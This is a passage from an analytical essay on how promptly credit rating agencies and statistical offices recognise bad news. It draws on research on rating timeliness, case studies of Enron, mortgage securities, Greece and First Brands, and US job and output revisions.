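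Event studies have the same bias as Altman and Rijken's timing estimate. They start from downgrades that happened, so they leave out the times when spreads jumped and no downgrade followed. Traders may also be predicting the agency's decision and the sales it will cause, as well as the borrower's health. Prices also reflect much besides default. *Market dynamics associated with credit ratings* (Gonzalez, Haas and colleagues, 2004), a review by economists at European central banks, cites an estimate that expected losses from default explain only 18% of the variation in the extra interest that companies pay on their bonds, while taxes explain about twice as much.

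Market prices and default scores are not much help with private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. The loans seldom trade, so there is no daily price to compare with a rating. Many of the borrowers also have no listed shares, and therefore no market value to put into a score like Altman and Rijken's.

### Raters paid by investors

Altman and Rijken found that upgrades lag more than downgrades, which suggests that borrowers' fees aren't the main cause of delay. If they were, downgrades should lag more. Fees could still matter, since downgrades might have come even sooner without them.

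*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) offers a better test by comparing Moody's, which borrowers pay, with Rapid Ratings, which sells its ratings to investors by subscription. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify default risk. A through-the-cycle method could explain that difference, so Cornaggia and Cornaggia adjusted for Moody's preference for stable ratings. Moody's still lagged, so that preference doesn't fully explain the delay. Rapid Ratings also did better at ranking companies by risk.

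The extra delay may have causes other than borrowers' fees. Beaver, Shakespeare and Soliman (2006), in *Differential properties in the ratings of certified versus non-certified bond-rating agencies*, compared an agency certified by the SEC with one whose ratings served only as investment advice. The certified agency was generally more conservative, which they linked to the many contracts that depend on its ratings. Because a downgrade can change the terms of a loan, such an agency has good reason to hesitate before issuing one.

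*Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?* (Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2016) tests part of this explanation by studying an investor-paid agency that gained certification. Its ratings had been timelier than those of a certified agency paid by borrowers, and had treated good and bad news more evenly. Both differences persisted after certification, so certification by itself does not make an agency slow. However, contracts may take years to start relying on a newly certified agency, so the result does not rule out an effect of the contracts.

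Egan-Jones is another investor-paid agency, and comparing its ratings with S&P's helps to separate the effects of method from those of incentives. According to *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, Egan-Jones uses the same scale and rating definitions as S&P and also rates through the cycle. Their stated methods therefore cannot explain why their ratings differ, although differences in their statistical models could.

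The advantage of investor-paid agencies over issuer-paid ones can also change. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis, in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, found that this lead weakened after US reforms between 2002 and 2006, and that each kind of agency came to anticipate the other's ratings. Generous ratings have been more persistent. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that the large agencies' legal settlements with the US government did not prevent generous ratings.

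*The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) offers a theoretical explanation for why investor-paid ratings have not become dominant, even if they are better. Investors who do not subscribe can benefit from the research of those who do, so too few are willing to pay. In the model, investor-paid ratings are more accurate, but producing them leaves society worse off overall because several agencies do the same work.

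### Government ratings in the pandemic

Covid-19 reached almost every country within months, so rating agencies could easily tell when the danger began. *Sovereign credit ratings during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Tran, Vu and colleagues, 2021) examined 603 actions by S&P, Moody's and Fitch on government ratings between January 2020 and March 2021. The three agencies made 99 downgrades, affecting 48 countries. In the six months from February 2020, S&P downgraded about 16% of the governments it rated, compared with 25% in the six months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Yet the world economy was expected to shrink by 4.4% in 2020, far more than the 0.1% it shrank in the earlier crisis.

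A smaller number of downgrades does not prove that the agencies were late, because they may have expected the damage to be temporary. The timing of their reviews is stronger evidence. European rules require agencies to announce two or three review dates a year for each government, but let them act sooner if circumstances change. After controlling for the economic outlook and other factors, Tran and colleagues found that the probability of a downgrade rose by 0.14 percentage points for each month since the last review. Downgrades occurred in about 1.9% of their observations, so a six-month gap would raise the probability by almost half of the average. They concluded that agencies had often waited for the scheduled date.

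A government last reviewed in May 2020 already had a rating that took the pandemic into account, so it was less likely to need a downgrade in July than one last reviewed in January. Some link between old reviews and downgrades would therefore appear even if agencies had ignored their review schedules. The result is consistent with agencies waiting for scheduled dates, but the size of the effect probably overstates how much they waited.

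The Bennett Institute's *Sovereign credit ratings during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021) suggests that the agencies may have reacted slowly because they faced little competition, had no money of their own at risk, or had too few analysts to review everyone at once. It does not test these explanations. Moritz Kraemer, who co-wrote the paper, had been S&P's head of sovereign ratings. The agencies declined to comment to Bloomberg, whose *Ratings Companies Reacted Slowly to Covid Crisis, Research Shows* (2021) also mentions a report by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an independent research group, which concluded that the agencies did their job well.

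A warning can come later than it should and still give investors new information. When an agency announced a negative outlook, meaning that a downgrade was possible in the next year or two, the government's spread rose by an average of 0.71 percentage points by the next day, relative to days without an announcement.

### The agencies' defence

Rating agencies can defend their slowness by pointing out that they offered to move faster and their users objected. In January 2002, Moody's announced that it was considering larger, faster downgrades and reviews that would take weeks instead of months. It then consulted investors, companies and financial authorities. According to Altman and Rijken, Moody's repeatedly heard that investors valued stable ratings and did not want them just to follow market prices, so it kept its policy. Investors can already see the market's opinion in the price, so a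 rating that copied it would add no information.

Rating changes are also expensive for the people who rely on them. Many funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, and some regulations and loan contracts have similar limits. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that when many investors follow the same rule, one downgrade can make them all sell together, pushing prices down sharply and possibly leaving the borrower short of cash. If the trouble then passes, the damage from those sales was unnecessary. By Altman and Rijken's figures, a fund with 100 bonds would see about six rating changes a quarter under S&P's policy and about 40 under the one-year score. Many of the extra changes would soon reverse.

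This is a strong case for ignoring small and temporary declines. The case is weaker when a decline lasts, because the forced sales are only delayed, and anyone who buys the bond in the meantime pays too much. The eventual downgrades are also larger, averaging about 1.6 notches for S&P compared with 1.3 for the one-year score.

Users of ratings also want different things, so a single rating cannot fully satisfy all of them. In a 1998 survey, 70% of investors thought that ratings should reflect recent changes in risk even if those changes were likely to reverse within a year. In a later survey, most investors thought ratings were accurate most of the time, but many were unhappy with their timeliness. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that users disagree because borrowers and traditional fund managers want stability, while traders and risk managers want early news.

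### What averages hide

The seven-month delay is an average over all downgrades. Altman and Rijken's data contain roughly 1,300 downgrades but only about 150 defaults, so most of the downgrades were of companies that survived. The same average could come from delays that were all close to seven months, or from many short delays and a few that lasted years. The second pattern would hurt investors far more if the long delays came before defaults.

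On average, S&P was good at keeping future defaulters out of its safer grades. Of the companies it rated BBB− or higher, 0.31% defaulted within three years, compared with 0.41% to 0.58% for the point-in-time scores. But a low default rate is weak evidence of how much warning investors got before the few defaults. Altman and Rijken also recorded ratings only at the end of each quarter, so a company that collapsed in six weeks might show only one rating change in their data.

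Löffler's stricter test is his best evidence that agencies can see past temporary trouble, but it has a larger gap. It leaves out the last 18 months before every default, when a late downgrade does the most harm, because he needed 18 months of later data to calculate each trend and ended a company's series when it defaulted.

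## Case histories of late downgrades

Official inquiries into single failures cover the last months before a default almost day by day. Investigators for the US Senate also interviewed analysts and obtained internal emails, so they could sometimes determine when an agency recognized a danger as well as when it announced it.

### Enron, 2001

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all rated its debt investment grade (BBB− or better, or Baa3 or better on Moody's scale) until four days before the filing. The ratings and most of the events in the table below come from the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), the share prices from the same committee's *Rating the Raters* (2002), and the October bond prices from Dawn's *Enron debt sinks on credit crunch* (2001).

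| Date in 2001 | Event | Moody's, S&P, Fitch | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October | Enron announces about $1 billion in charges | Baa1, BBB+, BBB+ | Notes due in 2006 yield 2.3 points more than US Treasuries |
| 22 October | Enron reveals an SEC investigation | Baa1, BBB+, BBB+ | Shares at $20.65, down 20% in a day |
| 26 October | Enron has drawn about $3 billion from its credit lines | Baa1, BBB+, BBB+ | Notes at 80 cents on the dollar, 8.34 points above Treasuries |
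| 8 November | Enron restates four and a half years of profits | Baa2, BBB, BBB− | Shares at $8.41 |
| 9 November | A rival, Dynegy, is in talks to buy Enron | Baa3, BBB−, BBB− | Bonds rally |
| 28 November | The merger looks unlikely | B2, B−, CC | Shares just over $1 |

Concealment explains the longest part of the delay. Enron had lobbied for a better rating since 1999. In *Testimony of John Diaz*, Diaz (2002) told the committee that Enron's executives gave Moody's what they called a "kitchen sink" disclosure of the company's finances. The disclosure left out several important partnerships, and Moody's raised the rating in March 2000. In *Testimony of Ronald M. Barone*, Barone (2002) cited a press estimate that Enron had disguised $3.9 billion of loans as hedges since 1992. Barone, who managed S&P's work on Enron, defended the agency at the hearing by saying that the problem was fraud rather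 than ratings, Fox News reported.

But some of the trouble was detectable. In March 2001 Enron sent shareholders a proxy statement, the document that companies issue before their annual vote. It named Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, as the general partner of an entity that did business with Enron. S&P's analysts told the committee's staff that they did not read proxy statements. That month *Fortune* asked people how Enron made its money, and an S&P analyst replied, "If you figure it out, let me know." Reading the proxy statement would have exposed the conflict of interest, though not the size of the losses behind it.

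Investors did no better than the rating agencies before October. According to Barone, Enron often borrowed at lower interest rates than other companies rated BBB+, so its lenders thought it safer than S&P did. Its bonds fell only after the *Wall Street Journal* described Fastow's partnerships on 17 October. By 37 days before the bankruptcy, the bonds had lost a fifth of their face value, but all three agencies still had Enron at its original rating.

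The delay in November had a different cause. On 8 November Moody's decided to cut Enron to Ba2, two notches below investment grade, and telephoned the company to tell it. Enron replied that its merger with Dynegy would bring in up to $1 billion more, and Moody's held back its press release. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs found that a senior Citigroup banker also called Moody's chief executive about the possible downgrade. Bankers financing the merger then agreed to change terms that had allowed them and Dynegy to withdraw if Enron lost its investment-grade rating. The next day Moody's announced Baa3, the lowest investment-grade rating. It published a junk rating 20 days after first deciding on one. Most of that delay is publication lag, unless one accepts Moody's view that the improved merger terms were new information that justified a better rating.

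Moody's had good reason to hesitate, because a junk rating could have caused the failure it was meant to signal. S&P's cut to BBB− on 9 November was enough to let creditors demand $690 million, under an agreement the agencies had not known about. The cut to junk made another $3.3 billion payable, as de Rouffignac (2001) reported that day in *Enron downgraded to junk bond status; bankruptcy a risk*. In *Market Flash* (2001), dated 21 November, analysts at the bank Credit Suisse First Boston called S&P's view of Enron's cash position optimistic but also warned that a downgrade could cripple the company.

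Many investors also hoped the merger would rescue Enron. Its bonds rose on 9 November because Moody's had stopped short of cutting it to junk, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Moody's downgrades Enron but not to junk bond status* (2001). GlobalCapital's *Enron Debt Hovers At 25* reports that some of its debt, apparently the bank loans, stayed above 99 cents on the dollar until the junk rating and then dropped to the low 50s. S&P had said on 9 November that its rating depended on the merger, so a careful reader knew to expect a downgrade if the merger failed.

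Fees from Enron explain little of the late downgrade. They made up less than a quarter of one percent of Moody's revenue in 2001, and the Senate staff doubted that agencies felt much pressure to please companies that had to buy a rating anyway. The staff put more weight on the agencies' lack of curiosity. After the agencies learned of the $690 million debt, none asked Enron whether it had others like it.

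### Mortgage securities, 2006 to 2008

A mortgage-backed security pays investors from the monthly payments on a pool of home loans. The bank that creates it divides the pool into tranches, and the lower tranches absorb losses first. The top tranches can therefore earn an AAA rating even when the loans are subprime (made to borrowers with poor credit). A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repackages tranches from many such securities and divides them again.

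By February 2010, 93% of the subprime securities from 2006 that had started with an AAA rating were below investment grade, compared with 11% of those from 2004, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of a Senate subcommittee led by Carl Levin and Tom Coburn. Across all kinds of structured finance, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third of them had been AAA (Benmelech and Dlugosz, *The Credit Rating Crisis*, 2009).

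The agencies had recognised much of the danger a year before they acted on it. In July 2006 S&P revised its model and concluded that subprime securities needed 40% more protection against losses to earn an investment-grade rating. Moody's raised its own requirement by about 30%. Both applied the stricter standard to new securities but not to those they had already rated, even where the loans were of the same kind. The mass downgrades started on 10 July 2007, when Moody's downgraded 399 securities. S&P downgraded 498 two days later. In the first week of that month, S&P had issued more than 1,500 new ratings, nearly as many as in an average month that spring.

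Market prices had fallen more than four months before the mass downgrades. The ABX indices tracked the cost of insuring groups of 20 subprime securities against default, with a separate index for each rating (Reserve Bank of Australia, *The ABX.HE Credit Default Swap Indices*, 2008). *ABX widening stokes credit fears* (2007) reported that the newest BBB index lost more than 30 points between mid-January and 27 February 2007, ending at 67.12. But BBB tranches lose money long before AAA ones, so this fall did not show that the AAA ratings were wrong. Later falls are harder still to interpret, because investors' shrinking appetite for risk and their fear of being unable to sell contributed a good deal to the collapse in prices from the summer of 2007 (Fender and Scheicher, *The ABX*, 2008).

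S&P and Moody's told the Senate subcommittee that they had not retested securities they had already rated because actual payments would predict losses better than a model could. That principle is reasonable for old loans, but many of these loans were less than a year old, and the borrowers could often keep paying only if rising house prices let them refinance. Several S&P managers told the subcommittee that they had also held back because they lacked the staff and models to retest everything and feared disrupting the market. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* also documents these reasons from emails.

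The rating agencies were severely short of surveillance staff. Moody's had 26 analysts watching more than 13,000 CDO securities. At S&P, almost half of the mortgage surveillance staff also helped to rate new deals, and in December 2006 nearly 1,000 deals had data more than a month out of date. In February 2007 Ernestine Warner, who ran that group, reported that a colleague thought the ratings would not hold through the year. She added that she lacked the resources even for her existing work. A staffing study that April put the shortfall at seven people. Meanwhile, the three largest agencies' combined revenue had risen from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

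Fees are a much more plausible explanation in this case than in Enron's, because a few investment banks regularly brought the agencies deals and could take them elsewhere. Former Moody's managers testified that they could lose their jobs if market share fell. Fees also help explain the staff shortage, because new ratings brought in more business than checking old ones.

S&P's surveillance group also worked under informal limits. In July 2007 a senior executive complained in writing that the group could downgrade a security only after actual losses, and preferably by no more than three notches at a time. The executive was describing the kind of partial correction that Altman and Rijken had inferred from the pattern of S&P's company ratings, although those ratings came from a different department.

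Faster downgrades would have solved only part of the problem, because many of the AAA ratings were wrong from the start. S&P's CDO model put the tendency of mortgage securities to default together at 40 out of 100. The former head of its CDO group told the subcommittee that the figure should have been 80 or 90. Someone who bought a wrongly rated security when it was issued would have overpaid, however quickly S&P corrected the rating.

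### Greece, 2009 to 2010

How late the Greek downgrades came depends mostly on what one counts as the harm. In October 2009 a new government announced a budget deficit far larger than its predecessor had reported. Greek ten-year bonds yielded about 1.4 percentage points more than German ones that month, and about 3.1 points more by March 2010. Over the same period S&P lowered its rating by one notch, from A− to BBB+. It then cut the rating three notches to BB+, which is junk, on 27 April, four days after Greece asked for rescue loans and five days before it obtained them. Moody's did not cut Greece to junk until 14 June, when it lowered its rating four notches at once. Fitch kept Greece at investment grade until January 2011.

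Moody's and Fitch cut Greece to junk after the rescue, and S&P did so just before it. But all three rated it junk more than a year before it imposed losses on its private bondholders in March 2012. The false deficit figures explain why the ratings were too high before October 2009. Afterwards the agencies lowered them in small steps while the spread more than doubled. They may have hesitated for the same reason as with Enron. The European Central Bank accepted government bonds as security for loans to banks only if the rating was high enough, so junk ratings could have cut Greek banks off from their main source of cash. The central bank waived that rule for Greece in May 2010.

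### First Brands, 2025

First Brands, an American maker of car parts such as wipers and brakes, collapsed within weeks. In early September 2025, its loans due in 2027 traded at about 95 cents on the dollar, according to Bloomberg Law's *DISTRESS WATCH* (2025). On 12 September the *Financial Times* reported that the investment firm Apollo had bet against the company months earlier, and the price of the loans plunged. By 25 September it had touched 32 cents, according to Bloomberg's *First Brands’ Loans Drop After Finance Units File Bankruptcy* (2025). Fitch cut the company's rating from B to CCC that day and then withdrew it, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Fitch*. First Brands filed for bankruptcy on 28 September, three days after the downgrade, with the loans at about 36 cents.

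Fitch's warning came three days before the bankruptcy and the market's only 16 days before, a lag of 13 days. A price in the mid-90s, in cents on the dollar, means lenders expected to get nearly all their money back, so they had misjudged the company almost as badly as Fitch had.

Both relied on accounts that left out a large part of what First Brands owed. The company sold its unpaid invoices to financiers for immediate cash (factoring) and seems to have had other financiers pay its suppliers early and wait for repayment. Neither arrangement counted as debt on its balance sheet, and Fitch later attributed the collapse to billions of dollars of such financing. In August the company had told investors that its first-ranking debt, after subtracting its cash, was 1.9 times its annual earnings. Debtwire's *First Brands’ financial tune up raised red flags that Wall Street overlooked* (2025) cites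 a source who put the ratio at three after removing adjustments for acquisitions, but that figure also left out the factoring.

Lenders to First Brands had some warning signs. A few years earlier, the company had refused to show one fund the records of two of its financing programmes. In August 2025 investors demanded an independent check on its earnings, and a $6 billion refinancing failed. But the loans paid high interest, and their price hardly moved. One investor told Debtwire that "the numbers were always too good to be true," but only after the collapse had begun.

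Apollo's bet shows that somebody had doubts months before, yet the price fell only when a newspaper reported them. Enron's bonds had also fallen after a newspaper story. Researchers who use prices to judge ratings would have found a B rating and a calm loan market on 11 September 2025, and seen no sign of delay. When traders and analysts read the same incomplete accounts, comparing prices with ratings misses the part of the delay they share. Fitch's 13-day lag looks short beside the average of about seven months that Altman and Rijken measured, but only because the market was late too.

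Fitch's B rating meant that First Brands was risky. According to figures in Barone's testimony, almost 36% of the companies that S&P first rated B defaulted within fifteen years, compared with under 7% of those first rated BBB. But Fitch failed to warn that the danger was close.

### Hindsight and selection

All four borrowers were investigated because they failed or needed a rescue. Choosing cases this way makes every warning sign look reliable. Suppose the bonds of 100 investment-grade companies fall to 80 cents on the dollar, as Enron's did, and ten of the companies default within a year while the rest recover. An investigator who studies only the ten defaults will find that the price fell before every one. An agency that had cut all 100 to junk would have been wrong about 90 of them. If the companies had debts that fell due on a downgrade, some of those 90 would have failed because of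 it.

Recoveries are easy to overlook. Moody's cut Ireland and Portugal to junk in July 2011, when investors feared they would follow Greece. Both repaid their private bondholders in full, with the help of official loans, and later regained investment grade. First Brands' loans fell below 90 cents on the dollar in April 2025 and soon recovered. Successful warnings are easy to overlook too. More than half of the companies that S&P initially rated CCC defaulted within fifteen years, but senators have no reason to hold a hearing about a default that an agency has predicted for years.

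Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. Students he had told the result rated it more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Similarly, an independent analyst told senators at the Enron hearings in early 2002 that he had found several problems in the company's filings by reading them the night before. He already knew that Enron was bankrupt, and he did not test himself on the filings of companies that were still solvent.

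The mortgage inquiries have the same weakness. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* lists a 2004 report by a US bank regulator among the warnings that agencies ignored. In the quoted passage, the regulator warns of losses on subprime loans, but first says that house prices were unlikely to "plunge nationwide". The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, warned against saying that nobody could have foreseen it. Some people plainly did foresee it, but to know whether the agencies should have listened to them, we would need to count the equally confident warnings of disasters that never came.

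Records made before the outcome are stronger evidence. Moody's chose a junk rating for Enron on 8 November without knowing that the merger would fail, and S&P tightened its mortgage model in 2006, before most of the losses. The emails call for more caution, because investigators selected them from a great many and somebody in any large firm is usually predicting trouble. Leaving old securities out of the new model was company policy, so the evidence for it does not depend on whose emails the investigators printed.

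A fair sample would include companies by a rule that ignores their outcomes, such as every company whose bonds fell below 80 cents on the dollar while it still had an investment-grade rating. Researchers would follow each company for a fixed period and count recoveries, mergers and rescues along with defaults. They would have to keep borrowers whose ratings an agency withdrew, or First Brands would drop out of the data three days before it went bankrupt. To limit hindsight, they could ask analysts which companies to downgrade based on old filings from both failed and surviving companies, with names and later events removed.

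Such a study would have to be large. If under 7% of BBB companies default within fifteen years, about 0.4% default in an average year, so collecting 50 defaults would take roughly 11,000 company-years of data. The study would also need the agencies' internal files on borrowers that recovered, because without them nobody can tell whether analysts knowingly disregarded a temporary problem or failed to notice it. Senate investigators obtained files on the failures because the failures were a scandal, and they had no such reason to request the others.

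## Revisions to official statistics

Statistical offices leave a fairer record than inquiries into failed companies, because they revise their figures in good years as well as bad. An office publishes an estimate, then uses fuller data to publish a better estimate of the same quantity, so anyone can calculate the difference. The fuller data can take years to arrive. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of national output 30 days after each quarter ends. BEA (2026) says its most complete source, an economic census, comes only every five years.

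### How the US government counts jobs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) usually reports each month's number of jobs on the first Friday of the following month. According to *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (Pinheiro and Quinlan, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, BLS surveys about 121,000 businesses and government agencies, which have some 631,000 workplaces. BLS measures how much employment grew at workplaces that replied in both of the last two months and applies that rate to the previous month's total, so errors build up from month to month. Only about 55% of replies arrive in time for the first estimate, but over 90% arrive by the second, a month later.

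The survey misses businesses that have just opened, because they cannot enter the sample until at least a year after hiring their first worker. Businesses that close stop replying, but so do many that are still open. *Measuring Payroll Employment* (Decker, 2026) explains that BLS assumes workplaces that stopped replying grew as fast as the rest, so that the jobs it wrongly counts at closed businesses make up for those it misses at new ones. BLS then adds a forecast of the remaining difference, based on about five years of tax records. This forecast, known as the birth-death model, accounted for more than 70% of the private job growth that BLS first reported for the year to March 2025.

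Once a year BLS checks its total for March against unemployment insurance tax records, which cover about 97% of jobs. It publishes the correction, called the benchmark revision, the following February. BLS spreads the correction evenly over the months leading up to March. Even if the survey was accurate until December and then missed a sudden collapse in jobs, the revised figures would show the shortfall growing steadily from April. The revision therefore measures the size of the error well but is a poor guide to when it began.

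### The size of recent errors

The final revisions below come from BLS (2025) and BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The 2026 figure comes from BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), and the earlier preliminary figures come from American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026).

| Count for March of | Preliminary revision | Final revision | Latest figure as a share of all jobs |
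|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 | −0.4% |
| 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 | −0.5% |
| 2026 | −79,000 | Due February 2027 | −0.1% |

None of these figures is adjusted for regular seasonal swings in hiring. With that adjustment, the 2025 revision was 898,000 (Sheehan, 2026, *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000*).

People watching for a downturn care about job growth, which is a small difference between two very large totals, so even a half-percent error in one total can greatly distort it. When BLS published the revision in February 2026, it also cut job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, or from about 49,000 jobs a month to about 15,000, Reuters (2026) reported.

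Pinheiro and Quinlan found no lasting change in the character of benchmark revisions between 1980 and 2025, or in a longer series starting in 1965. Most annual revisions were within half a percent of the total, and the one for March 2025 was only just outside that range. Decker is more worried, because the 2025 revision to private employment was the largest since 2009, and revisions between the first and third monthly estimates were more than twice as large in 2020–2025 as in 2015–2019. These monthly revisions were about the same size as in 2007–2009, however. The two analyses are compatible, because recent revisions are large compared with those of a calm period but not unusual compared with those of past recessions.

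The source of the errors has also changed. The birth-death model accounted for an average of 82% of the large revisions in 2009, 2010 and 2012, but 14% of the one in 2025. Most of the 2025 error therefore came from the survey, either because businesses that reply grow differently from those that do not, or because their answers differ from their tax records. BLS has found it harder to persuade businesses to take part.

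Past benchmark revisions also help to predict later ones, according to Pinheiro and Quinlan. If BLS's estimates used all the available information, nobody could predict their errors from earlier ones. S&P's rating changes were predictable too, but BLS's errors come from its methods and data, and there is no sign that it is holding back a conclusion it has already reached.

### Why turning points are harder

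Erica Groshen, a former head of BLS, has argued that revisions grow when the economy turns. BLS in effect assumes that businesses that have not yet replied are doing the same as those that have. This works well while conditions are steady, but at the start of a downturn many companies switch from hiring to cutting jobs, and the assumption can be wrong for several months in a row.

Quinlan and Pinheiro (2025), in *BLS Payroll Revisions*, found only partial support for this. Large downward revisions often came near recessions, but many came at other times. They seemed to predict a recession up to eight months ahead, but most of that relationship disappeared without the 1980 recession. Revisions do tend to follow a month-to-month pattern around recessions, but it usually became clear only after the recession had started, and the statistical test for it missed the 2001 and 2008 recessions. Groshen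 may be right about why the errors happen, but treating every large revision as a warning would have produced many false alarms.

The birth-death model has a similar weakness because it projects the past forward. For April to December 2009, it added 990,000 jobs to the count, a figure BLS later cut to 585,000, according to BLS's *Introduction of Quarterly Birth-Death Model Updates in the Establishment Survey*. At the time, BLS updated the model only once a year, so the forecast relied on tax records that ended 13 to 21 months earlier. Updating it each quarter with newer records would have lowered the forecast to 730,000, so the annual schedule accounted for about 260,000 of the 405,000 excess jobs. BLS switched to quarterly updates in 2011, but they would have left the 2008 error just as large.

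### Output at the end of 2008

BEA's first estimate for the last quarter of 2008, published on 30 January 2009, showed output falling at an annual rate of 3.8%. BEA revised the rate to 6.2% four weeks later and to 8.9% in July 2011 (BEA, 2011). The July 2011 rate means the economy shrank by about 2.3% in three months, compared with about 1% under the first estimate. Congress passed a large stimulus package in mid-February 2009, when the published figure was still 3.8%.

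For the first estimate, some sources had data for only two months of the quarter, so BEA had to make assumptions about the third. Recessions also make the source data worse, because some firms close and others return incomplete surveys or none.

BEA's usual measure of reliability leaves out about half of this error. It compares the first estimate with the third, published about two months later, and the average difference from 2000 to 2024 was 0.52 percentage points. The third estimate for late 2008 was a fall of 6.3% (BEA, 2019), which differed from the first by 2.5 points, about five times the average. Later revisions added another 2.6 points. The early figures correctly showed a fall but badly understated its depth, and the 2011 revision did not change the timing of the downturn.

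### Waiting for the revisions

The NBER committee that dates US recessions waits before announcing them, partly because the data are revised. In January 2008, NBER explained that it holds off until activity has fallen so far that the decline would count as a recession even if a recovery began immediately. This policy helps explain why the committee took a year to announce the recession that began in December 2007.

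The committee takes even longer to announce that a recession is over. It announced on 20 September 2010 that this one had ended in June 2009. For the six recessions since 1980, the average delay in announcing the end was 15 months, about twice the average for the start. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement September 20, 2010* (2010), members waited for BEA's revisions that July and August. Jeffrey Frankel, a committee member, explained in Belfer Center's *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim End of Recession* (2010) that they also had to be confident that any new downturn would count as a separate recession.

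Some of the data changed later. The 2010 announcement put the low point for jobs in December 2009, but NBER now puts it in February 2010. A committee that had relied on the job figures alone would have had to correct its date.

Frankel (2008), in *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim Recession*, wrote that the committee's job is to be "definitive, authoritative, but not fast". Forecasters, consultants and newspapers can try to be first, and people who use the dates would be confused if the committee kept changing them. That is a good defence of the committee, but it leaves the public relying on others to be both fast and right. In May 2008 Edward Lazear, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told reporters that the data were "pretty clear that we are not in a recession" (Econbrowser, 2008). Output figures at the time still showed slight growth.

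The job figures gave a better warning. In early February 2008, BLS reported that employers had cut 17,000 jobs in January, the first month after the peak. Initial job reports are generally good at identifying downturns, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Initial Jobs Reports from BLS are Very Good At Identifying Downturns* (2025). But a fall of 17,000 is well within the normal range of revisions, so that report alone could not establish that a downturn had begun. By May, BLS had reported losses for every month of the year so far, which was much stronger evidence.

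### Greece's deficit

The American statisticians were waiting for data, whereas parts of the Greek government already had information that the published figures did not reflect. In spring 2009 Greece reported a budget deficit of 5% of national output for 2008 and forecast 3.7% for 2009. That October, after an election, the new government raised the 2008 figure to 7.7% and the 2009 forecast to 12.5%. By November 2010 the figure for 2009 was 15.4%.

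The recession explains part of the rise for 2009, but it cannot explain the revision to the 2008 figure, because that year was already over. The earlier accounts had left out unpaid hospital bills, among other things. In January 2010 the European Commission blamed weak procedures and the statisticians' lack of independence from the government. Waiting longer would not have corrected figures like these while the same people controlled what went into them.

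The direction of revisions can help distinguish concealment from ordinary error. Concealment should make the first figures look too good, whereas ordinary errors should fall on both sides of zero. Since 1980, half of the benchmark corrections to monthly US job growth have been between −59,000 and +57,000, and the average has been close to zero. But a run of errors in one direction does not prove concealment. US benchmark revisions were negative in ten of the 13 years from 2014 to 2026, under presidents of both parties, and the known weaknesses of the survey and the birth-death model could explain this.

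### The cost of correcting in public

In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of BLS, Erika McEntarfer, and alleged that its figures were "rigged". He pointed to large monthly revisions and to the preliminary revision that cut the March 2024 job count by 818,000, but gave no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data, according to American Action Forum. BLS published that cut in August 2024, less than three months before a presidential election, when it embarrassed the Democratic administration, so it is poor evidence that BLS was helping the Democrats. American Action Forum also cites an estimate that the loss of confidence in official statistics may have cost the United States about $20 billion in output, though such an effect is very hard to measure.

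The economist then expected to replace McEntarfer had said he preferred the more accurate quarterly figures, which come out seven to nine months late. Relying on them would mean fewer embarrassing corrections, but the public would learn of a downturn like the one in 2008 more than half a year later.

Greece prosecuted Andreas Georgiou, the statistician who corrected its accounts. He took over the national statistical office in 2010 and put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, a figure the European Union's statistical office accepted. Prosecutors accused him of inflating the deficit. The courts eventually cleared him of that, but in 2017 they convicted him of failing to put the figure to a vote of his board.

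BLS cannot benchmark the US unemployment rate, because no fuller count of the unemployed exists to compare it with. Decker warns that the lack of benchmark revisions does not make the rate more accurate than the job count. If politicians punish visible corrections, officials have a reason to prefer figures that cannot be benchmarked, or to publish later.

### Faster substitutes

Economists can use a nowcast, an estimate of the present made before complete data arrive. Quinlan and Pinheiro compared several fast indicators by asking how often each would look worse in a randomly chosen recession month than in a randomly chosen month of growth. Guessing would score 50%. New claims for unemployment benefit scored about 90%, an index of 85 monthly series from the Chicago Fed 96%, and a business conditions index from the Philadelphia Fed 98.5%. For predicting the state of the economy a year ahead,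 the scores fell to between 52% and 62%. These indicators are therefore much better at recognising a recession that has already begun than at giving advance warning of one. The high scores may also be too high, because today's versions of the indices include revisions that nobody had at the time.

Fast data were most useful in March 2020. BLS asks employers about the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and most of that month's job losses came later. Weekly benefit claims rose to unprecedented levels in the weeks ending 21 and 28 March. The NBER committee normally gives claims little weight, but it used these as evidence of a sudden collapse.

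Nowcasts can also give false alarms when something unusual distorts the data. In March 2025 GDPNow, a model run by the Atlanta Fed, estimated that US output was shrinking at an annual rate of 2.8%. A surge in gold imports had made the estimate too low, because the official output figures largely exclude gold bought as an investment. BEA's first estimate put the rate of decline at only 0.3%.

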